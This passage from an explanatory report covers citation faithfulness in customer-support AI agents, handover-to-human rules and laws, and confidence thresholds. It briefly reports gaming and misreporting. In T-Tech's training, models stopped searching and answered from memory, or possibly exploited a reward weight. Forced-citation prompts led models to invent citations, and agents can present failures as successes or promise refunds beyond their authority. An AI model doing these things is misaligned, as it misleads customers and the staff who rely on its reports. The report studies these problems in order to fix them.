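A judging model then searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had been given, and the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. So Opus 5 often quoted too little of a text that supported its claims. The higher share doesn't show where Opus 5 got the details missing from its quotations, since a model may well remember standard advice about aspirin. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations must support every point in a sentence, most of them did better. The shop could give its agent the same instruction, which would make its citations correct more often but not necessarily more faithful.

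### Choosing evidence before or after writing

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, the model selects its evidence and then writes from it, so the citations are a by-product of the writing. The evidence can therefore influence the answer, and this is the most promising of the common designs for faithfulness. It doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the shop's agent could select the electronics article and still write "21 days" from memory.

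Other systems cite while they write. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a "fast" mode in which citations appear "at the exact moment the model uses" a piece of the supplied text. This describes the timing reasonably well, but a model can also attach a citation to a fact it recalled from training. In Cohere's default mode, "accurate", the model finishes the answer before adding any citations. "Accurate" refers to how precisely the citations line up with the words of the answer.

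Salesforce's Prompt Builder uses a separate service to add citations. Nigam, Gite and Kasimala explain in *Grounding Enterprise AI with Live Web Retrieval and Verifiable Citations* that the service takes the finished response and information about the sources, works out where citations belong and inserts them. The sample code in Salesforce's *Get Started with Citations in Apex* also sets the citation mode to "post_generation". Nigam and colleagues say the citations let users trace a response to "the original sources that informed them", but a service of this kind cannot determine which sources those were.

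Suppose the shop's agent takes "21 days" from the electronics article on Monday and from memory on Tuesday. The reply and the retrieved passages are the same on both days, so the citation service receives identical inputs and has no basis for attaching different links.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a function that takes an answer and a set of facts and returns the facts that support the answer. The shop could even get citations for an answer written by a staff member. A stricter threshold makes the function return fewer but stronger citations, which should improve their correctness.

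*C²-Cite* (2026) describes systems that write an answer without citations and then use the model's hidden states or attention patterns to trace its sources. Like the deletions in ContextCite, these methods can measure how much a source influenced the answer, though not always reliably.

Adding citations after the answer is written can also make them more complete. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, nearly all on the same 8-billion-parameter model. On ALCE, the more advanced method that cited afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, while its counterpart that cited during writing included 37%. On a set of fact-checking claims, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness and 27% for coverage, compared with 75% and 74% for citing afterwards. The 94% and 27% are hard to reconcile, because the correctness score includes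 recall, which the paper defines almost the same way as coverage.

For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. Their study compared citations with reference lists and didn't test what had influenced the answers, so the advice may suit a company that only wants correct links but doesn't help one that wants to know what its agent relied on.

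### Letting the model type the reference

A model that writes a web address can invent one, so providers usually have software supply it. OpenAI advises developers to have the model write only a short ID, such as "block5", which their software then turns into a link or a highlighted passage. At ServiceNow, the model generates the citations, but the addresses come directly from the tools it used. The software hides malformed links but would still show a well-formed link to the wrong article.

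Anthropic's *Citations* applies the same idea to quotations. Software splits each document into sentences, the model points to the ones it is citing, and the software copies their text. This prevents misquotation, which was common among the weaker models that Zhang and colleagues tested. For example, only 69.0% of the quotations that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to type itself matched the source.

Developers can also give the model text that it can read but not cite. In Anthropic's function, this applies to a document's title and a field for background information. If the shop wrote "premium members have 30 days" in that field, the note could influence an answer without appearing in a citation.

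The shop also has to take care to record what the agent read. OpenAI's *File search* describes a tool that searches a company's files and returns the search results only if the developer requests them. Without those results, the shop couldn't later work out which passages the agent used for a reply.

| Function | What a citation contains | What the provider promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's citations | Characters, pages or blocks of a document, with the text found there | In a May 2026 version of the page, Anthropic guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents"; it doesn't guarantee a citation for every item requested |
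| OpenAI's formatting guide | A source ID and, optionally, line numbers | No automatic check; the developer's own code must validate the citations |
| OpenAI's file search | A file's ID and name, and a position in the text | A reference to a file, without the supporting passage |
| Salesforce's service agents | A web address and the part of the reply it supports | A format for optional citations, which the company's software must display |
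| Cohere's citations | Part of the answer and the documents cited for it | Closer alignment with the answer's wording in the default mode |
| Google Cloud's grounding check | The supplied facts that support the answer | A score that roughly estimates the share of supported claims |
| ServiceNow's agents | A link taken from a tool's output | No malformed addresses; the model is told not to assume citations |

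Anthropic makes the strongest guarantee in the table, but it guarantees only that the source exists. None of these providers guarantees that the cited text influenced the answer.

Salesforce also lets developers bypass the model with code that always returns particular citations. Such a citation can be faithful by design if the same code decides the answer, for instance by reading the limit in clause 4.2 and calculating the last day for a return. But if the model writes the answer and the code adds the same link every time, the link is not evidence of what the answer was based on.

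### Requiring a citation for every claim

Asking an agent for citations can change its answers. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Before You Speak*, tested this on an Amazon shopping agent. They compared a carefully written prompt with one that also told the model to cite its sources. On questions from real conversations, the retrieved reviews and product information supported 83.9% of claims without the citation instruction and 95.5% with it.

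The difference was larger when the search had found nothing useful. On 60 such questions, the agent always indicated that it lacked the information when told to cite. With the other prompt, only 37% of the agent's answers fully matched the product facts. The citation rule may have made the model rely more on the retrieved text or leave out claims it couldn't cite. Only the first would make its citations more faithful, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test which happened.

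The citations were much weaker. About 71% of them supported their sentence, and half of the sentences with citations had at least one wrong citation. Only 52% of all sentences had a citation. In a two-week trial with more than 10 million customers, better-supported answers raised engagement with the agent by 3 to 10%, but engagement doesn't measure whether customers got the right answer or opened a source.

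A strict rule can also lead the model to cite whatever seems to fit. When Zeng and colleagues added the citation instructions to a prompt shared by several features, the model could invent citations in features that didn't need any. A company that requires a citation for every claim should therefore also tell its agent to drop claims it can't support.

### Sources that conflict, are out of date or are missing

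OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to cite both sides when sources disagree and to describe the disagreement. This works well in a research report, but a customer asking how long she has to return headphones needs one answer. The shop could instead rank its documents, so that the terms of sale take priority over help articles. Either rule can prevent a one-sided answer, but neither shows which document the agent used.

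Outdated sources are harder to handle, because an answer can cite one faithfully and still be wrong. A developer can put the date of the last update next to the text, as OpenAI does in one example, but this only helps if the model uses the date correctly. Removing old versions from the search is more reliable.

When the search finds no relevant source, the agent should say so. This rule discourages answers from memory, so it may improve faithfulness as well as correctness. It has no effect when the search returns the right article and the model doesn't use it.

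### A rule set for the shop

arc42, a project on software architecture, publishes sample requirements for a support assistant. At least 98% of factual claims must have support in the retrieved passages, measured weekly on 500 or more questions, and every answer that makes factual claims about the product or the customer's account must link to an approved document. The shop could start with a shorter set of rules for its returns agent:

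1. The agent searches only current texts, and each clause has a fixed ID.
2. Every sentence that states a period, a price, a right or a refusal ends with a clause ID. If the sentence also depends on the order, it gives the relevant fact, such as the delivery date.
3. Software rejects any ID that the search didn't return, and prints the words of the clause below the reply.
4. A second model checks that the clause and the order support every detail. If they don't, the agent corrects or removes the sentence.
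5. If two texts conflict, the terms of sale take priority.
6. If no clause covers the question, the agent says so.
7. The log keeps the complete input, including the system prompt and the full text of every passage.

Suppose the shop cuts its limit from 21 days to 14 in clause 4.2 but forgets to update the help article. It delivers headphones on 4 June, and the customer asks to return them on 22 June, 18 days later. The search finds both the clause and the article. Following rule 5, the agent writes, "Your return period ended on 18 June, 14 days after delivery on 4 June," and cites clause 4.2. The clause exists, the quotation is exact, and the clause and the order together support every detail.

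The shop could still lose a dispute over this reply. The customer may have read the help article, which gives her until 25 June. As Moffatt's case showed, a tribunal may not expect her to check it against the terms. Rule 5 should therefore require the agent to explain the conflict and pass the case to staff, who can also correct the article. Even then, the rule works only if the search returns both texts.

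The first six rules can't show whether the agent took "14 days" from the clause. With the log from rule 7, staff could change the limit in the stored input to 17 days and run the case again to see whether the answer changes. Under arc42's requirements, the system stores only the identifiers of the retrieved sources, which wouldn't be enough to repeat the case if someone had since edited the article.

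### How T-Tech trained its agent

A company can also train its agent to keep to its sources. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026), Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues did this at T-Tech for an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. The agent can look up their applications and search the programme's rules, but it can't change accounts. The study describes no citations shown to customers, so it is about the evidence behind the answers rather than the links.

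Human operators' replies can be unsuitable as training material because operators can see records that the agent can't. A checking agent running on GPT-5.2 split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each claim in the knowledge base and the recorded customer data. It could fully verify 74.8% of them. About half of the roughly 2,190 others involved missing or incomplete customer records, and the rest involved gaps in the documents or in the rules for handling cases.

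The checker flagged 25% of the claims as lacking full support, but a manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected. Stoianov and colleagues had also tuned the checker to flag too much rather than too little. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of its flags were right and it found 90% of the real gaps. If those rates held for the whole set, about 18% of the claims would lack full support.

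T-Tech used the unverified claims to find out what its knowledge base and tools were missing. In one case, an editor added a rule that the status of a referral is updated within 96 hours. The company also trained a model on operators' replies with the unsupported claims removed, but it met the customer's need in only 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for a model trained to imitate GPT-5.5. Deleting every unsupported claim can evidently leave a reply that is not much use to the customer.

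Both the imitation-trained model and the final one started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The imitation-trained model learned from GPT-5.5's searches and answers in real support conversations, after the researchers had removed examples with flagged answers. The final model learned by reinforcement learning on 4,270 conversations. Its reward was:

Reward = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2 × p × q) × penalties

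Here p measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer. The value c measures how many of the verified facts in the operator's reply the answer covers, and is capped if the answer doesn't address the customer's need. The value q is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved. The penalties apply to broken rules and to overlong or malformed output.

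Suppose all the agent's claims have support (p = 1), it covers half of the verified facts (c = 0.5), and it found every relevant section (q = 1). Without penalties, the reward is 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85. If p falls to 0.5, the reward halves to 0.425. If the agent retrieves nothing that supports its claims, its reward is zero, even if the claims are true.

The term with q was needed because models trained in earlier runs nearly stopped searching the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns. Adding it reduced the share of answers with flagged errors from 32.5% to 26.7%. Doubling its weight raised the share to 30.7%, perhaps because the agent could then reach the maximum reward with less accurate answers.

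### Why perfect search results barely helped

The researchers tested the models on 500 conversations that the company's old bot had failed to handle. GPT-5.5 judged the written answers:

| Fault | Imitation-trained model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Used facts from outside the evidence | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Distorted the evidence | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Contradicted the evidence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Broke a rule for replies | 12.2% | 6.3% |
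| At least one fault | 13.6% | 8.6% |

The final model also answered in more conversations (88.9% compared with 60.2%), but its responses met the customer's need less often (71.5% compared with 80.4%). The error rates depend heavily on the judge. Three other judging models flagged between 1.5% and 9.5% of the final model's answers, but all three ranked it above the imitation-trained model.

Stoianov and colleagues then replaced the agent's search results with exactly the right passages in 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base. The final model's error rate fell from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the entire knowledge base, about 47,000 tokens, lowered its error rate only from 17.5% to 17.1%. A sample of 207 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but poor search clearly wasn't the main cause of the errors.

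Judging by the table, the problem was that the final model often distorted the evidence it had. It rarely brought in outside facts. In an example the researchers constructed, an agent finds the rule that a status is updated within 96 hours and tells the customer that her bonus will arrive within 96 hours. If that agent cited its sources, it would link to a real and relevant passage that had influenced the answer but didn't support it. A better search engine wouldn't prevent this, but checking each claim against the passage might.

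### Results with real customers

T-Tech first tried several agents on 19,118 customers over nine days. Human assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each trained model and compared the answers with the evidence available to the agent. They found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitation-trained model's answers and 0.6% of the final model's. Critical errors occurred in 3.1% of the imitation-trained model's reviewed conversations and 0.9% of the final model's.

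The company then compared the final agent with its old bot, which followed a fixed decision tree. The trial lasted eight days and included about 17,500 conversations per system.

| Measure | Old bot | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers' repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
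| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Mean satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Operators also spent 30.4% less time per customer. The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant, and only about one conversation in ten received a rating.

The rise from 63.3% to 80.8% can't be attributed entirely to the reward for supported claims, because the new system also had a different model, better documents and new tools. In the earlier trial, the imitation-trained agent closed 82.2% of conversations and the final agent closed 84.4%. The reward seems to have done more to reduce errors than to keep conversations from reaching operators.

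A conversation can close without the customer's problem being solved, as Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge. The customer may give up, or may accept a wrong answer and find out later. More than a quarter of contacts with the new agent were followed by another within 48 hours, though some of these may have been about something else. The fall in repeat contact is still a good sign, since it would probably have risen if the agent had merely got rid of customers.

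In a separate review of 722 conversation segments with the final agent, assessors found critical errors in about five segments, or 0.7% (95% interval 0.3 to 1.6%). An error counted only if at least three of five assessors agreed on it. Less serious errors were much more common. In the first weeks after launch, reviewers recorded some error in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.07%.

### Supported by the evidence, but perhaps not based on it

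The fall in unsupported claims from 5.0% to 0.6% is some evidence about what the answers were based on. If nothing the agent retrieved supports a claim, the claim probably came from somewhere else, such as model memory or a misreading. But a claim that the retrieved text supports didn't necessarily come from that text. An agent could remember a bonus amount, retrieve the passage that states it and repeat the remembered figure. It would earn the same reward as an agent that had read the figure in the passage.

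This is a realistic possibility because the final model was trained on thousands of conversations about one programme and may have memorised that programme's rules. Khan and Bhuyan propose a penalty for citations that follow planted words, but it wouldn't reveal this because it tests where a link goes.

T-Tech could test whether the agent's citations show what its answers were based on by changing a bonus amount in a copy of its knowledge base and asking the agent about it. Stoianov and colleagues report no such test, and they caution that an eight-day trial and about five weeks of monitoring don't show how the agent will perform when the programme's rules change.

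## When an agent must hand over to a person: rules and laws

In handover by rule, a company decides in advance that certain cases go to a person, whatever the agent would have answered. For example, if a customer of the shop writes that her headphones burned her ear, the agent hands her over even if it has found the right safety article. In handover by confidence, the agent hands over a case when the estimated chance that its answer is right is too low. A company probably needs both, because an agent can be confident and wrong, and some correct answers should still come from a person.

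### The rule triggers

| Trigger | Example at the shop | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | "Is there anyone real I can talk to?" | The agent treats this as a question and answers it |
| The topic is reserved (fraud, safety, legal threats) | A battery burned the customer | A keyword list flags "I work for a lawyer" and misses "it melted my desk" |
| The search found no source | She wants to return engraved headphones | The search returns a loosely related article |
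| Sources conflict | The terms give 14 days and the help article 21 | The search returns only one of them |
| The policy doesn't cover the case | The courier left the parcel with a neighbour, who then went on holiday | The agent stretches the nearest clause to fit |
| The agent lacks authority | The refund is above the agent's limit | The agent promises the refund before the software blocks it |

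Ordinary code can handle a "talk to a person" button or a limit on refunds. Most other triggers depend on what a text means, so a rule such as "hand over if the sources conflict" is only as reliable as the method used to detect the conflict.

A missing source is hard to detect because a search nearly always returns something. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the search of a support agent in live use on 309 past questions that each had a matching help entry. The right entry was among the top 50 results for 97% of the questions, but after re-ranking it came first for only 56%. A language model that read the top 20 results picked the right entry for 81%. An agent that hands over to a person whenever the top result doesn't fit would therefore hand over many questions that the knowledge base covers. Every question in the test had a matching entry, so the test doesn't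 show how often the agent notices that one is missing.

### Who decides, and when

A model can recognise a request for help however the customer words it, including "I give up, is anybody there?" But models apply handover rules inconsistently. Most of the models Deng and colleagues tested passed a customer to a manager just because she asked why an error had happened. A persistent customer might also persuade a model to make an exception.

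Fixed code gives the same result for the same facts, and staff can read the rule afterwards, but it can act only on what someone has turned into a field or a keyword. Code that checks the refund limit will not detect a burn that the customer mentioned two messages ago. A system can also use the model to identify such details and code to determine what happens next.

The best time to check for a request for a person or a reserved topic is before the agent drafts a reply, so that the customer never sees a risky answer. But missing or conflicting sources can be detected only after the search has run, and some faults, such as a sentence that no article supports, appear only in the draft. A check after drafting can catch these, but it delays the reply and works only if the customer hasn't seen the draft yet, which rules out chat windows that show the words as the model writes them. A separate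 check that the agent is authorized to act is needed before any action, because some actions, such as refunds, are hard to reverse.

### A system where the model proposes and code decides

In the system Wu and colleagues describe, a model reads the customer's message, sorts it into one of seven kinds of request and flags whether the case seems to need a person. The software then searches the help entries while checking the company's rules against the customer's data. The model reads the combined evidence and chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand the case to a person.

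In Wu and colleagues' system, code makes the final decision on handover. It bases the decision on a record of clarifying questions and requests for a person, which it resets when the customer changes the subject. A single word such as "agent" therefore doesn't automatically end a conversation that the software could have finished, and the model can't keep asking clarifying questions forever. However, customers could have to ask for a person more than once. Wu and colleagues treat the limits as configurable settings and don't report their values.

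After the launch, a review of live conversations rated 89.52% correct with the new system and 79.00% with an older one that only searched the help entries and answered from them. These figures are weak evidence about handover, because an agent could answer well and still hand over too often or too rarely. Wu and colleagues also had not fully labelled their test data for whether the agent chose the right action.

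### Handover precision and recall

Handover precision is the share of handovers that were needed. Handover recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent handed over. Suppose the shop's staff review eight cases:

| Case | Needed a person? | Handed over? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer types "human please" | Yes | Yes |
| A battery burned the customer | Yes | Yes |
| The refund is above the agent's limit | Yes | Yes |
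| The terms and the help article disagree | Yes | No |
| No clause covers the request | Yes | No |
| An angry customer disputes a clear rule | No | Yes |
| The customer asks how long she has to return headphones | No | No |
| The customer asks where her parcel is | No | No |

The agent handed over four cases, and three of them needed a person, so its precision is 3/4, or 75%. Five cases in total needed a person, so its recall is 3/5, or 60%. Low precision wastes staff time and makes other customers wait longer. Low recall is usually worse for the customer, because the agent answers when it should have handed over.

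### The NatWest triage agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. The agent asks questions and classifies each case so that the right specialist team receives it. A second model checks for reasons to end the chat early, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. If it finds one, it directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line. In this design, a model rather than fixed code determines when to hand over.

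This second model achieved precision and recall above 90% in all the key handover scenarios. Atreya and colleagues measured this with a set of trigger phrases, but they don't report the number of tests or the result for each scenario. Trigger phrases test whether the model recognises the signals its designers thought of. The model may still miss the distress of a customer who has just lost her savings if it shows only in short, confused replies.

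Precision also depends on what share of cases need a person. The table compares an invented test, in which half of the cases do, with ordinary use, in which 5% do. In both, the agent hands over 90% of the cases that need a person and 10% of those that don't.

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases that need a person | 500 | 50 |
| Rightly handed over | 450 | 45 |
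| Wrongly handed over | 50 | 95 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |

A bank that measures 90% precision in a test could still find that most of its handovers in live use are unnecessary. This may be an acceptable trade-off for distressed customers.

The other main result, the agent's accuracy in classifying cases, comes from around 3,000 synthetic scenarios. Language models played the customers, using transcripts of real phone calls and the bank's records. With GPT-5, the agent's accuracy was 30.6% higher than the bank's old phone menu's. When the bank's own experts talked to the agent, the gain was 16.0%. The simulation may not explain the whole difference between the two gains, because the experts' figure is an average over several rounds of testing. Still, the experts' figure is the safer guide to what real customers would experience.

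Atreya and colleagues also compared an automatic judge with the experts. The two agreed on 79 to 92% of yes-or-no ratings for matters such as compliance and factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration, which isn't much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Although the judge was rating the agent's replies rather than looking for vulnerable customers, the result is a reason to have people check any handover trigger that depends on emotion.

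The agent's filters also block messages that aren't in English. A fraud victim who panics and writes in her first language surely needs a person, so the agent should hand over when its filters block a message for this reason.

### What should travel with the case

The person who takes over needs enough to continue without asking the customer to start again. For the shop, that would be:

- the customer's question in her own words, with the relevant messages and order details;
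- every passage the search returned, including those the agent didn't cite;
- the agent's draft or last reply, with its citation;
- any notes or instructions that were also in the agent's input;
- the reason for the handover, stated specifically.

"Low confidence" is a poor reason for a handover because it doesn't show the person taking over where to look. They can start with the conflict between the two sources if the reason is "Clause 4.2 gives 14 days, but the help article gives 21".

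The staff screen that Wu and colleagues describe covers much of this list. It shows the question, the necessary context, the agent's attempted reply, the help entries the search found and the company rules that matched. They don't mention a reason for the handover among the items shown, although the system's log records the rationale for the agent's final decision.

Staff also use the screen to mark which entry would have solved the problem. If the search ranked that entry too low, the case becomes training material for the ranking model. If no entry fits, the case goes to the people who maintain the search and the help entries. This can make later answers better supported, but the marked entry may not be the one the agent used.

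### How an unfaithful citation can mislead staff

In an earlier example, the shop's agent refused to take back a camera on day 25 because of a note about frequent returns, but cited only the 21-day limit. Suppose staff had put that note on the wrong account, and the customer now asks to speak to a person.

The staff member who takes the case checks the limit and the dates, finds them right and confirms the refusal. She had no reason to open the note containing the mistake, because the citation was correct, so reaching a person did not help the customer.

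An unfaithful citation can also send a case to the wrong team. If the software assigns cases by the document the agent cites, a complaint about faulty headphones will go to the payments team when the agent cites the refunds article.

Labelling the link "supports this reply" instead of "reason for this reply" would at least avoid a false claim about what caused the reply. In a disputed case, the staff member could also read the order and the policy before the agent's draft. Otherwise she may anchor on the draft, as people in *The Decision to Verify* anchored on a chatbot's answer.

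### California's 15-minute rule

California's governor signed AB 1609, a law on customer service chatbots, on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States and protects customers whose account address is in California.

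A covered business can't present its chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. During regular business hours, it must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it offers customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits under 15 minutes each and one hour in total.

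The 15-minute limit allows some leeway, because a business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to achieve compliance. The limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business also doesn't break the law if an emergency, an outage or something else beyond its control prevents it from complying.

The law exempts:

- services with a free option that customers can pay to upgrade;
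- phone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules;
- lines reserved for employees or other businesses;
- hospitals' communications about health care, including billing;
- consumer reporting agencies.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

The law covers only one of the six triggers, the customer's request for a person. An agent that finds no source, or finds two that conflict, may keep answering until the customer asks for a person. That person doesn't need the authority to solve the problem, because the law's definition includes anyone who provides customer service or support for the business. A handover policy that ignores a first request would be risky because the 15 minutes start when the customer asks.

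### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that would reach many more businesses. It would apply to any company doing business in the city, Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. It would cover every customer service system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including old phone menus. *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, explains that failing to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice.

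Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes the rule as requiring a quick connection to a person when a chatbot can't help. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, from Chatbots Behaving Badly, describes a looser requirement. A company that offers no route to a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule, but could rebut the presumption. The route would be a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address or a callback.

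| | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed; hearing scheduled for 19 November 2026 |
| Businesses | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Any doing business in the city |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No fixed number of minutes; help must be "reasonable and timely" |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |

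The city's proposal comes closer than California's law to regulating what the agent tells customers. A company that promises customer service could break the proposed rule by repeatedly and unreasonably giving irrelevant or erroneous information. An agent that keeps answering "30 days" when the limit is 21 might therefore cause a violation, regardless of what it cites.

Companies would also have to compile figures, at least once a year, on how many conversations their systems resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure helps check the first, because a customer who gives up can look like one whose problem is solved. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out, though, that the required logs don't show whether the person who took over fixed anything.

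The city announced the proposal without a start date. Samuel Levine, who heads the department, said the date would depend on how many comments it received, and promised companies a transition period. In a 2026 client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department in general.

A narrower European Union rule, Directive 2023/2673, covers financial services sold at a distance. It gives consumers the right to request and obtain human intervention when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. It would apply to a bank selling loans online, but not to the shop.

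### The businesses' objections and the consumer case

Business groups objected mainly to California's time limits. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute limit in an early version of the bill too rigid. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), led a coalition against the bill and warned in April that time limits would rush staff into mistakes and put customers' data at risk. This worry is reasonable for handovers, since hurried staff are more likely to accept the agent's draft and its citation. The longer limit, appointment option and good-faith standard in the final law should reduce the pressure.

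In May, CalChamber also asked that companies be allowed to have automated systems try to help before customers could request a person. The final law doesn't allow this. A company can still have its agent answer first, but it can't hide the option to reach a person until the agent has finished. In June, CalChamber asked whether any live representative would count or only one able to resolve the issue, and it wanted outages to count as an excuse. Legislators added the excuse for outages but didn't require that the representative be able to resolve the issue, which makes compliance cheaper and the law less useful to customers.

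The consumer case for these rules is that customers can be harmed when they can't get past the software to a person. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who wrote the California bill, accepts that automated systems handle routine requests efficiently, but argues that they struggle with cases that need judgement, and that delays can cut people off from medicines or travel. In New York, Levine accused companies of using technology to ignore complaints and "stymie refunds". *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), by the consumer group Protect Borrowers, says the city cited the group's research with Columbia Law School.

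The survey evidence is weaker. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill, cites a 2024 article about a company's survey of 594 consumers. In it, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 28% of that group, or about 23% of everyone asked, would wait more than five minutes. Many customers might therefore give up well before California's 15 minutes are up. The survey predates today's AI support agents, and it measured people's preferences, not whether a person solves their problem more often.

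Software companies are already adapting. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handover into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Zendesk therefore earns more when its AI agent keeps a case than when it hands the case over, so a company should set its own handover rules and check them against cases its staff have reviewed.

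## How confidence thresholds for handing over are set

With a confidence threshold, the agent hands over to a person when the estimated chance that its answer is right falls below a set level. The best level depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a handover, and on how accurate the estimate is.

### The cost rule

Suppose a handover costs the shop $6 in staff time, and a wrong answer costs it $40 on average in refunds, postage and complaints. A right answer from the agent costs almost nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then:

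Expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × $40

Cost of handing over = $6

Answering is cheaper if (1 − p) × 40 is less than 6, which means that 1 − p must be below 0.15. The agent should therefore answer only if p is above 85%. For any pair of costs:

Threshold = 1 − (cost of handover / cost of error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the probabilities are accurate.

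If a handover still costs $6, the threshold is 50% when an error costs $12 and 99% when an error costs $600. If an error costs less than a handover, the agent should always answer. The shop could therefore set different thresholds for different topics, though a fixed rule should still send some cases, such as a burn from a battery, to a person however confident the agent is.

The harm from an error is hard to estimate because part of it falls on customers, who may never complain. A shop that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low for its customers.

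### Ten points of overconfidence

If the agent's estimates are always 10 percentage points too high, a threshold of 85% means it answers whenever the true probability is above 75%.

| True probability | Agent's estimate | Expected cost of answering | Loss compared with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | $10 | $4 |
| 80% | 90% | $8 | $2 |
| 85% | 95% | $6 | $0 |

If 250 of the shop's 1,000 cases are spread evenly over this range, the average loss is $2 and the total is $500. Overconfidence of 20 points would affect twice as many cases and double the average loss, for a total of about $2,000. Underconfidence also costs money, because an agent whose estimates are 10 points too low would hand over cases with a true probability between 85% and 95%, at an average loss of $2 each.

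The shop could correct a constant error by raising the threshold to 95%. Errors that vary from case to case are harder to correct. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a limit on the extra cost of wrong estimates for agents that hand over to a stronger model. If the threshold follows from the costs, the average extra cost per case is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. For the shop, that is $40 × 0.10, or $4 per case. The actual loss in the example is $0.50 per case, because most cases are too far from the threshold for the error to change the decision.

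Shaikh concludes that better estimates matter more than a more elaborate decision rule. The agent does the most harm when it is confident and wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh made up to 30% of the agent's failures look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases handed over fell from 47% to 37%. A company that sees fewer handovers therefore can't assume that its agent has improved.

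### When the person can be wrong too

The cost rule assumes that the person who takes over always gets the case right. Shaikh's version includes the probability q that whoever takes over is right:

Threshold = q − (cost of handover / cost of error)

If the shop's staff are right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 85% to 80%. At 80% confidence, answering costs 0.20 × $40 = $8, and handing over costs the same, $6 + 0.05 × $40 = $8.

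Staff accuracy on ordinary cases probably overestimates q, because the cases an agent hands over tend to be harder. In Shaikh's test on 257 programming tasks, the stronger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 55.7% of those the weaker model had failed. Staff who read the agent's draft first may also repeat its mistake, as with the refused camera. If staff were right in only 80% of the cases handed to them, the formula would give a threshold of 65%. The shop would then do better to improve its handovers than to let the agent answer more cases.

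### Where the estimate comes from

Software can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This works best when the model has to choose from a fixed list. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a sales assistant that uses an open model with 35 billion parameters to choose whether to commit to a quote, commit with conditions or hold. The assistant uses the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. The researchers also had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

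They then measured calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. For example, 80% of the decisions made with 80% confidence should be right. They grouped decisions with similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The average gap was 1.6 percentage points for option probabilities and 12.5 points for stated confidence.

A written reply is harder to score this way, because a model may divide its probability between "21 days" and "three weeks" even though they mean the same thing. The shop could ask the model to choose between possible limits before it writes the reply. The shop would also need a model whose provider gives access to the probabilities.

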